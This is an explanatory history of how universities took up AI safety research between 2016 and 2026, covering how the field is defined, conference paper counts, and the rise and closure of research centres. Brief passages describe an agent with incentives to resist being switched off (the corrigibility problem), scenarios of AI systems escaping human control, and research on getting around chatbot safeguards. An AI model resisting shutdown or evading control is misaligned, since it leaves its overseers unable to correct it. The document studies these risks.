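# How universities took up AI safety, 2016 to 2026

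## What counts as university research on AI safety?

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through error, misuse or loss of control. An example of error is a driver-assistance system failing to detect a pedestrian in fog, and an example of misuse is a novice growing a pathogen with step-by-step help from a chatbot. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, loss of control covers scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. This could involve one system or many, and could happen by accident or because someone chose to release a highly autonomous agent. It could also happen gradually, as AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

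Companies, government institutes and nonprofits do much of the research on AI safety. Universities also do a good deal of it, mostly in computer science departments, though some philosophers, lawyers and policy scholars work on it too. The amount depends on what counts as safety research. Under a fairly narrow definition, about one in twelve papers at two of the largest machine-learning conferences in 2026 were about safety.

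Alignment, the best-known branch of the field, means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a matter of propensity, meaning what a system tends to do with its capabilities rather than what it can do. The report leaves open whose intentions count, since developers, users, a particular community and society as a whole may want different things. A system can therefore be aligned with its user and still be unsafe, for example if it helps that user poison a reservoir.

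### The border with AI ethics

AI ethics is research on the harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. A typical subject is a hospital algorithm that refers too few Black patients for care.

That algorithm is also an AI system causing serious harm through error, but it isn't treated as a safety problem, partly because the two communities explain failure differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers blame the social system whose inequities the AI system has learned and now spreads. Safety researchers therefore look for technical means of control, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose interests the objective served, and to want affected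 people involved in the design and regulators monitoring the result. The communities also disagree about which harms deserve attention, though some of their technical problems are nearly identical, such as working out why an opaque model gave a particular answer.

What counts as AI safety depends partly on the purpose of the definition. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts in the 2025 edition of their report but left them out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

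### Broad and narrow definitions

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest definition in serious use. A project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from building and using AI, including harms as different as bias and bioterrorism. They concede that many researchers in practice use a narrower definition, which they call the Catastrophic Conception, under which AI safety means preventing catastrophes from future, more powerful systems.

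Two papers show why the choice of definition matters. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich added noise, blur, fog and compression to a standard collection of photographs and measured how far the accuracy of image classifiers fell. This is a study of robustness, a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are altered or differ from its training data. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues asked whether an agent that maximises a score could be designed to let its operators switch it off. An agent that loses points when switched off has a reason to resist, but one rewarded for shutting down has a reason to get itself shut down. They found no proposal that fully solved this problem.

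*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, including both kinds of work, and sorts them by the risk each addresses. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, which include the spoiled photographs, and the smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, which includes the off-switch problem. The ranking partly reflects the search, because "robust" was one of the three word stems used to find safety papers. Still, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh included robustness papers only if their stated motivation included a need for safe AI, the same rule they applied to every other paper.

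*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, used a language model to sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. It defines safety narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The off-switch problem fits this definition, but the photographs go into a separate class for reliability because an image classifier is a narrow tool. Its mistakes may kill someone, but it will not evade its operators or help anyone build a weapon. Because the classification depends on the kind of system under test, the study would count as safety if it instead tested a chatbot with prompts written to break its safeguards.

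| Subject of the study | Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Silva |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers on blurred or noisy photographs | Safety | Reliability |
| Prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards | Safety | Safety |
| Agents that accept being switched off | Safety | Safety |
| Racial bias in a hospital algorithm | Safety | Ethics |
| Training methods that protect personal data | Safety | Ethics |
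| Attacks that extract training data from a language model | Safety | Safety |
| How a toy model represents what it has learned | Safety | Safety |

The last row shows that research can count as "narrow" without being about catastrophe. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it gives the outputs it does. Silva counts it whenever it yields general insight into how models reason, even if the model is a toy.

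Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject a third option, which they call the Engineering Conception. It treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that finds and reduces hazards in built systems. This view would very likely reverse the verdict on the two papers, counting the photograph paper as AI safety research and excluding much abstract theory about agents that nobody has built.

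The number of papers counted as safety depends heavily on the definition. Silva compared labels with Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from many of the same conferences under a broad definition. Of the 4,317 papers in both studies, Roytburg and Miller classed 1,882 as safety. Silva classed only 27.3% of those as safety, with 31.0% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. The two studies mostly agreed on ethics, with Silva giving that label to 81.1% of the papers Roytburg and Miller had classed as ethics. Most of the gap on safety comes from the definitions. Noise in the labelling probably explains little of it, because a second language model given the same instructions agreed with Silva's model on the class of about 95% of papers.

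Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition. They argue that the borders of a discipline influence which projects get money and who gets invited to advise governments, so excluding work on bias does practical damage. They also deny that their definition covers everything. Research on whether a machine can legitimately hold power over people, for instance, need not be about reducing harm. Silva severely criticizes the narrow definition but uses it anyway, because AI companies use it to decide which risks oblige them to act. The narrow definition also has an advantage for tracking whether universities took up a new subject. Engineers have always wanted their models to fail less often, so under the broad definition a department could show decades of safety research without anyone in it having thought about loss of control. However, a narrow count leaves out people who sincerely regard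 their robustness work as safety research.

### Catastrophic and existential risk

In this field, catastrophic risk means the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a major war. Legislators have set a far lower threshold. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, which a bad industrial accident would exceed. The harm must arise from a single incident, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

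Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. For example, a recession is local and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning they would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify, however horrible, because humanity could eventually rebuild.

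So the two terms differ more in permanence than in the number of dead. Permanence also makes existential risk broader than extinction risk, which regularly confuses people outside the field. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), an Oxford research centre, suggested that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better term because everyone understands it, while "existential risk" is jargon. The wording matters in surveys because a researcher may think extinction very unlikely but a lasting loss of human control somewhat more likely, and a question that mentions only one will get a different answer from a question that mentions both.

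### Conferences, workshops and preprints

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind nearly all current AI, build their careers on conference papers, whereas those in most sciences rely on journal articles. The three most prestigious general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, several anonymous reviewers score it, the authors reply, and a more senior researcher recommends a decision, all within a few months. The conferences accept roughly a quarter of submissions. Silva counted 5,286 papers in the main track of NeurIPS in 2025.

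The main track is the selective, peer-reviewed part of a conference, and hiring committees care about it most. Workshops are one-day meetings held alongside it. A handful of researchers propose a theme, choose the speakers and run a quick, lenient review, and the conference provides a room. Many workshops publish no formal proceedings, so authors can present early work there and submit a finished version to a main track later, which is useful for a young topic. A workshop shows that enough people want to meet about a topic. Stronger evidence of quality comes from a steady run of main-track papers, because those have satisfied reviewers with no special attachment to the topic.

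Researchers usually post a preprint, a public draft that no reviewer has yet approved, and colleagues may read, cite and build on it months before a conference accepts it. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out of their study partly because so many authors post one while waiting for a conference's decision that including them would have counted the same work twice. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that safety research often appears first on preprint servers, and that some of the discussion appears only on online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Silva excludes workshops, as well as the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test of dangerous behaviour might well appear. Main-track counts therefore measure how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, but they are a poor guide to how much safety research exists.

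### Centres, groups and faculty posts

University press offices announce new centres, groups and professorships in much the same tone, but the commitments behind them are very different.

A research group consists of a professor and the doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers the professor supervises. Having one commits the university to almost nothing. The professor picks the topic and raises grants to pay for it, and can switch from computer vision to alignment without asking the department. If the professor leaves, the group usually leaves too.

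A centre is a named unit with a director, often drawing people from several departments. The university provides its reputation, some space and some administration, and normally expects outside money to cover the rest. Research staff tend to be on fixed-term contracts that end with the grant. A centre can therefore open quickly when a donor is interested, and close quickly when the donor loses interest or relations with the university break down. It makes a subject visible and gives people somewhere to work on it, but it doesn't oblige any department to keep employing them.

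A department can't easily reverse a faculty appointment. In the United States, a new assistant professor typically has about six years to earn tenure, and can then keep the job until retirement unless something goes badly wrong. British universities offer permanent lectureships after a shorter probation. In either country, the department may be committing itself to thirty years of salary and teaching, and every post it gives to safety is one that another field, such as theory or robotics, did not get. Colleagues argue about these decisions and vote on them. A post advertised in AI safety is therefore stronger evidence that a department accepts the field than a professor who was hired for something else and took up safety later, though students looking for a supervisor may not care about the difference.

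### Four signs of acceptance

A university field's acceptance of AI safety shows in its publications, academic posts, funding and researchers' stated beliefs. These four signs have different causes and change at different speeds.

Publication responds fastest because a doctoral student with a modest computing budget can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, find a new way around its safeguards and have a paper under review within months. The student can do this without holding any view about human extinction, since chatbots are interesting, their failures are easy to demonstrate, and the companies that make them are hiring. Publication counts can also rise when people doing much the same robustness research as before start calling it safety because reviewers and funders now look more favourably on the term.

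Faculty posts lag behind papers by years. A department may fill only a few posts a year, and hiring committees want candidates with a record of main-track papers, so a subject needs successful doctoral students before it can have professors. In the early years, one would expect many safety papers and very few safety posts, even in a department that fully supported the subject.

A few people can determine much of the funding. One foundation can pay for a centre, its staff and a cohort of doctoral students at a university where most of the faculty think the subject is silly. A government programme can do the same for reasons of national security. Grants therefore show that someone wanted the research done, but not necessarily anyone at the university.

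Belief is the loosest of the four and the hardest to measure. Surveys cover only people who choose to answer, and open letters list only people willing to sign, which is much riskier for a junior academic still looking for a job than for a famous professor with tenure. A professor can become convinced that AI threatens humanity and say so on television but go on publishing about something else entirely, while someone else can spend a career making language models harder to misuse without taking talk of extinction seriously.

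## How much has academic safety research grown?

Publications are the easiest of the four signs to count, because the big conferences list every paper they accept. In 2019, about one paper in 300 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS dealt with safety. By 2026, about one in 12 did.

Those figures come from a 2026 count of all 55,794 papers the three conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, ethics, general capabilities, or a combined class for truthfulness, reliability and explanation. The definition of safety is narrow, much like Silva's, so it excludes most robustness work on image classifiers.

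| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers at the conferences rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, from 9 to 999. Part of the increase came from the conferences accepting 4.44 times as many papers overall. The rest came from safety's share of accepted papers, which rose 25-fold, from 0.33% to 8.34% (4.44 × 25 = 111).

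The conferences had been growing for years before that. According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, although one of the five did not meet in 2014, which slightly exaggerates the increase. A topic could therefore have ten times as many papers as a decade earlier without making up a larger share of conference papers, so shares are a better guide than totals.

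The 111-fold figure is too low in one respect, since it compares three conferences in 2019 with two in 2026. If NeurIPS 2026 is as large as NeurIPS 2025 and has the same share of safety papers as the other two conferences, it will add about 440 safety papers. Safety's overall share of papers should barely change, because the three conferences have had similar shares.

The 25-fold figure is less certain because its 2019 baseline is only nine papers. If the language model had found five more papers from that year, the share would have grown 16-fold. Measuring from 2022, which had 48 papers, avoids most of this problem, and the share still rises almost ninefold in four years.

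### Why the counts differ

Silva's count covers ten conferences from 2020 to 2025: four in machine learning, three in natural-language processing and three in ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number rose 38-fold because the conferences grew 2.9-fold and safety's share of papers grew 13-fold. Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025, when there were 1,213 ethics papers.

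The two counts agree closely, but they divide papers into nearly the same four classes and use models from the same DeepSeek family, so a mistake in one could easily recur in the other.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, found a far larger number of safety articles but a smaller share of AI research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* classifies about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 as safety research, or about 2% of all AI research. Safety output grew 312% over the period.

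Much of the larger number comes from ETO's broad definition of safety research, which covers any research focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few bad side effects, in real-world conditions. Work on robustness for narrow models, explainability, bias and testing counts, but most work on privacy does not, and policy research is less likely to. A paper on keeping a tumour classifier accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner would probably qualify, though Silva would class it as reliability research.

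A broader definition should produce a higher share, but ETO also divides by a much bigger number, which is every English-language AI article in a database of journals, conferences and other sources, not just papers accepted by a few selective meetings. Much of this literature applies AI to something else, and someone training a model to read retinal scans, for example, may have no reason to write about safety. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts the number of articles on AI in medicine from 2019 to 2024 at nearly 200,000, about a tenth of all AI research in English.

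The 2% figure is also slightly out of date. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation for all AI articles in ETO's data gives roughly 1.9 million, so safety's share is now about 3%. Some of the difference may come from improvements ETO made to its database between the two releases.

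Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874, or 2.8%, as purely about safety and another 609 as a mixture of safety and ethics. That 2.8% is lower than Silva's 3.1% for the same years, which is odd because their definition was broad. One reason is that their data stopped before NeurIPS and ICML 2025, which had some of the largest numbers of safety papers of any conferences up to then. Another is that a language model assessed only the papers that contained one of their keywords.

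Roytburg and Miller's totals resemble Silva's, but the papers are mostly different. Silva's first screening classed 3,172 papers as safety research, and the published comparison implies that only about 680 of them appear among the papers matched with Roytburg and Miller's. The missing 2025 conferences account for some of the rest.

| Count | Papers searched | Safety papers | Share | Robustness of narrow models |
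|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three main conferences, 2019–2026 | 55,794 | 2,328 | 4.2% | Mostly excluded |
| Silva, ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 69,290 | 2,182 | 3.1% | Mostly excluded |
| Roytburg and Miller, twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 102,329 | 2,874 | 2.8% | Included |
| ETO, English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Over 2 million | About 45,000 | About 2% | Included |

### The jump between 2023 and 2024

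The sharpest rise came between the 2023 and 2024 conferences. At the three main conferences, the number of safety papers rose from 101 to 370 while the total number of papers grew by about a third, so safety's share rose 2.7-fold. Silva found almost exactly the same increase in share across ten conferences, from 1.5% to 4.0%, as the number of safety papers rose from 160 to 580.

Growth has since slowed proportionally but not much in absolute terms, and there is no sign yet of a plateau. Safety's share at the three conferences rose by 2.6 percentage points in 2024, 1.9 in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026.

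Authors submitted papers for the 2024 conferences between about September 2023 and May 2024, so many of the projects behind the jump must have started in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ETO's broader count also shows an especially big increase in 2023. *The state of global AI safety research*, ETO's first count, found about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022. The total for 2018 to 2023 was about 45,000, which means there were about 15,000 more articles in 2023 than in 2017, unless revisions to the database explain part of the difference.

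*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), an analysis of topics across AI research, also places safety and robustness among the fastest-growing subjects. But it groups the two together, so it can't show which of them grew.

There is no comparable count of safety's share of conference papers for 2016 to 2018. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that the number of peer-reviewed safety papers grew from 2016 onwards, which they attribute partly to the spread of deep learning (the use of large neural networks). Their search ended in November 2023, too early to capture the jump.

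### Universities and companies

All of these counts include papers by company researchers, who publish at the same conferences as academics and often write papers with them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington) and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). A keyword search followed by a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broad category that includes bias.

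Strauss and colleagues then divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half of it. By this count, the universities produced 438 safety papers and the companies 255.

Safety nevertheless made up a larger share of generative-AI papers at the companies (255 of 1,527, or about 17%) than at the universities (438 of 3,578, or about 12%). Strauss and colleagues also give totals of 1,272 and 3,140, but these exclude the safety papers, and dividing by them would give shares of 20% and 14%. All these percentages are higher than those at the conferences because the search covered only generative AI, where most of the new safety work is.

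Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, even though the data seems to omit OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. But citations are a poor measure of originality, because researchers who study a widely used model will cite the company that built it even if they think its safety research is mediocre.

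The comparison has other weaknesses. Six prominent American universities are not typical of universities in general. The sample includes research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would not count as papers at a university, but leaves out work Meta published only on its own website. Companies also choose what to publish. Strauss and colleagues noticed that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company was holding back work that might help competitors.

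Universities and public research institutes hold eight of the top ten places in ETO's worldwide ranking by number of AI safety articles for 2019 to 2024, which uses a broad definition of AI safety. Carnegie Mellon is first with 646 articles, and Microsoft is tenth with 326. An article with authors at both would count once for each.

Academics also seem to have driven most of the growth at the main conferences. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text was available, 107 had at least one author from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. Together that is about a tenth of the total, or less if some papers had authors from more than one of these companies. The search missed perhaps 10% of affiliations, which would not change that share much.

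Most of the new papers did not come from organisations set up to work on safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a specialist safety organisation, company safety effort or funder that the count tracked. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The number of papers with such links grew 30-fold, while the number without them grew 200-fold, from 4 to 804. Some of those 804 will have come from companies that the count did not track, so not all are academic. Still, a small group of committed people and their funders could not have produced this growth alone.

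### How far to trust the rise

Language models make mistakes when they sort papers, but random mistakes could not have created this trend. If all nine safety papers of 2019 were errors and the model kept making errors at the same rate, it would have wrongly labelled about 40 papers as safety in 2026, out of 999. If the model missed the same proportion of real safety papers every year, the totals would be too low but the growth in share would be unaffected. The error rate would have to climb steeply to produce a false rise.

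Silva checked the labels more thoroughly than most. After the first screening, Silva used a second pass to score how central safety was to each paper and removed those that mentioned it only as a side issue, leaving 2,182 of the 3,172 papers. The counts with and without the removed papers rose together, so those papers did not cause the trend.

The hard part was judging how central safety was to each paper. When a model from a different company repeated the exercise, it agreed with Silva's model on 85% of papers, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance because most papers passed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One of the study's two authors read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed and agreed with Silva's model on 29. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so shared errors would have gone unnoticed.

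The relabelling of robustness research as safety is a more serious worry, because it could become more common and a model that reads only titles and abstracts may classify papers by how their authors describe them. Silva's requirement that safety be a main goal helps a bit, but authors can overstate a paper's goals as easily as they can add a keyword. In 37% of the safety papers, the abstract doesn't describe any harm.

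Researchers can also start to count as safety researchers without changing their vocabulary or motives. Silva's classes depend on the system under attack, so a professor who spent 2019 fooling image classifiers and 2024 fooling chatbots would have entered the field by changing targets. About a quarter of Silva's safety papers deal with attacks, so there could be quite a few such people.

ETO's count is a rough check, because its definition includes both kinds of attack and would have included this professor all along. Its safety articles roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023. At the three main conferences, safety papers under the narrow definition rose 11-fold between 2019 and 2023, a period one year shorter. The sources are too different for a clean comparison, but we would expect this gap if part of the narrow rise came from people moving over from neighbouring subjects. ETO's labels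 are also imprecise. Its staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and used it to choose automatic rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article as safety. They then trained a classifier on the labels these rules produced. ETO acknowledges false positives and calls its totals estimates.

Relabelling could not plausibly explain all of the growth. Even if half of the 999 safety papers from 2026 were old work under a new name, and all nine from 2019 still counted, safety's share of papers would have risen more than 12-fold. A robustness researcher who now studies how chatbots can be tricked into giving dangerous instructions has also changed subject in a way that matters, whatever the reason.

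Omitting preprints and workshop papers, by contrast, makes the field look smaller than it is, especially in the early years, when safety researchers had less reason to expect main-track reviewers to welcome their work. One search that included preprints began with about 350 known safety papers and followed citations outward to collect nearly 4,000 from 2020 onward, though it favoured work connected to its starting list. If researchers who once only posted their papers online now send them to ICML, the conference counts will rise even if the amount of research stays the same.

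## Which university centres came first, and what became of them?

The first well-known university centres to study the dangers of advanced AI opened at Oxford in 2005 and at Cambridge in 2012. Philosophers helped found both, and neither was part of a computer science department. Berkeley opened a centre within computer science in 2016. Oxford closed its centre in 2024, while the other two were still running in 2026.

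### Oxford and Cambridge

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind the term "existential risk", founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Martin gave Oxford over £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it went to Bostrom.

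In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, Sandberg (2024) recalls an early staff of three researchers besides Bostrom, who worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because a European grant paid for it. The focus shifted to AI after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about what might happen if machines far surpassed human intelligence. While Bostrom was writing it, the institute hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, and held its first conference on AI, where Demis Hassabis spoke for a new company called DeepMind.

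Bostrom's staff didn't have to teach and faced less and less pressure to publish in the usual journals. This suited a subject with no accepted methods, but funders still influenced what they researched. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on the models insurers use to predict catastrophes. Sandberg considers this research useful but not a natural fit.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had three founders: the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had told Price that in pessimistic moments he thought an AI accident more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. When the university announced their plan for the centre in 2012, Price admitted that some of the ideas sounded like science fiction. He thought this was dangerous, because serious researchers might avoid a real risk for fear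 of looking silly, and he hoped Cambridge could lend the subject "academic respectability". The founders also wanted to study biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Oxford institute's administrator, became the centre's first executive director.

### The 2015 letter and grants

AI researchers could make the subject respectable among their peers in a way that a philosopher could not. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit then run entirely by volunteers, brought several dozen AI researchers to a private conference in Puerto Rico. According to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, the Cambridge centre helped to organise the conference and Tallinn paid for it.

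An open letter followed. Its first 70 or so signatories included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the three founders of DeepMind, and Tom Dietterich, president of the AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute later counted more than 8,000.

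Signing the letter committed people to little. It concludes that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" is important and timely, and that there are concrete directions to pursue now. Someone who dismissed the risk of extinction could agree with all of that, so the signatures are good evidence that safety had become an acceptable topic, but weak evidence of what the signatories believed about catastrophe.

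The list of names persuaded Elon Musk to give $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the Future of Life Institute announced awards of about $7 million to 37 of them in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. (Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a slightly lower total, $6.5 million.) Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, contributed $1,186,000 because there were more good proposals than Musk's money would cover, and because it worried that academics who were turned away might lose interest in the subject. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which sets out this reasoning, calls the competition the first to explicitly seek mainstream academic work on AI safety.

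The winners included Dietterich; Manuela Veloso, a past president of the same association; and Francesca Rossi, president of the main international AI conference. Dietterich proposed to build systems that detect situations their designers did not foresee, and then act cautiously or ask a human. Owain Evans, who would work at the Oxford institute, wanted to infer people's preferences from their behaviour even when they procrastinate or plan badly. Other projects dealt with autonomous weapons, legal liability and mathematical proofs that software works as specified. Some of this work was close to what the applicants might have done anyway, and GiveWell thought it fairly likely that some projects could have found money elsewhere.

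The circle of people involved was also small. Dewey helped run the competition while employed at the Oxford institute, whose researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total. Of that, $1.5 million went to Bostrom for a joint AI policy centre with Cambridge. GiveWell disclosed many friendships and past working relationships between its staff and the applicants, but it thought the panel had judged proposals on quality and had not unduly favoured insiders or mainstream academics.

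Excluding Bostrom's centre, the awards averaged about $150,000. The organisers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance, and capped overheads, the share a university takes for its own costs, at 15%. Some strong teams at leading universities withdrew between rounds. GiveWell suspected that the small sums had put them off, and that this was one reason the competition funded so little work on deep learning, the technique later used to build chatbots.

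A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy found it hard to judge how well the grant had worked, because the grant's main aim was to help a field grow.

### Berkeley puts a centre inside computer science

Berkeley announced its Center for Human-Compatible AI, headed by Russell, on 29 August 2016. Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook that a large share of the world's AI students learned from. His colleagues in the centre included the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths from Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern from Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja from Michigan. Much of the planned research was on reward learning, in which an AI system infers what people want by observing their behaviour instead of being given a written goal.

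Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, with the stated purpose of establishing AI safety as a field. It expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps build a career in it, and to give those already interested more time to work on it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make the work an accepted part of machine learning. Its then-unfinished research on how philanthropists had built new fields suggested that successful efforts very often included new academic centres.

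The other reason was Russell himself. Open Philanthropy knew of no other mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks it cared about, so it could not have set up a similar centre at another university.

The grant was about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. He had roughly $2.1 million from other sources, most of it already committed, and did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy, the centre's main backer, forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in the field.

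### A philosophers' institute and a professors' centre

Research jobs at the Oxford institute lasted only as long as their funding from outside the university. Bostrom hired people on contracts of two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them, which let him take chances on unusual candidates. But the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had the final say over appointments, and Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to hire senior researchers from other disciplines. This was a serious handicap because the institute increasingly wanted computer scientists.

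Russell and his colleagues already had professorships. If the grant had run out, they would have lost students and staff but kept their own jobs, and could have continued their research more slowly. Their doctoral students could earn degrees in computer science, publish at the conferences that count for hiring, and apply for the same posts as everyone else. The Oxford institute began to fund doctoral students only in 2018, and their subjects ranged from law to zoology.

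The Berkeley model works only where a senior computer scientist already takes the problem seriously. Bostrom needed only a donor and a university willing to take the money, so he could start eleven years earlier, when most AI researchers expected slow progress and saw little point in the subject. His institute could also study questions that computer scientists were unlikely to take up, such as how governments should handle a race between AI developers.

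The two groups had contact before 2016. Russell gave the keynote address at a 2013 conference on the philosophy of AI that Bostrom's institute hosted in Oxford, though his willingness to speak there doesn't show that the philosophers had persuaded him.

### Why Oxford closed its institute

The success of *Superintelligence* brought the institute much more money. Open Philanthropy made grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times the total the institute had received up to 2016 from the Oxford Martin School, Amlin and private donors. The staff reached about 40 shortly before the pandemic. By then the institute was larger than the faculty that housed it, according to Ough, and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers.

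In 2020 the faculty stopped the institute from hiring or raising funds, with occasional exceptions that the institute negotiated. Much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

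Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". In one case, after the funder and the university had both approved a small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account. But he also admits that the institute put too little effort into university politics, repeatedly misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

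The university has said very little about why it closed the institute. When Ough sent it detailed questions, it replied with the statement it had already issued. According to that statement, Oxford regularly reviews how best to organise its research and decided on the closure after such a review. The university acknowledged the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Bostrom says the university told him it did not have the operational capacity to manage the institute.

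Most of what is known about the faculty's grievances comes from people who worked for Bostrom. Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The individual offences were petty, such as using Gmail instead of the university's email, travelling without risk assessments, and once leaving the faculty to pay for a guest's forgotten SIM card. Some attempts to improve matters backfired. The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this went down badly. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had run the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom thinks this set the institute back by about a year.

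Then, in January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, with an apology, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In the email he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him during an investigation. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure, which Oxford has not disputed. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email came out, so the email can't have started the decline. But the suspension left the institute without its director for months while senior staff were looking for a way to save it.

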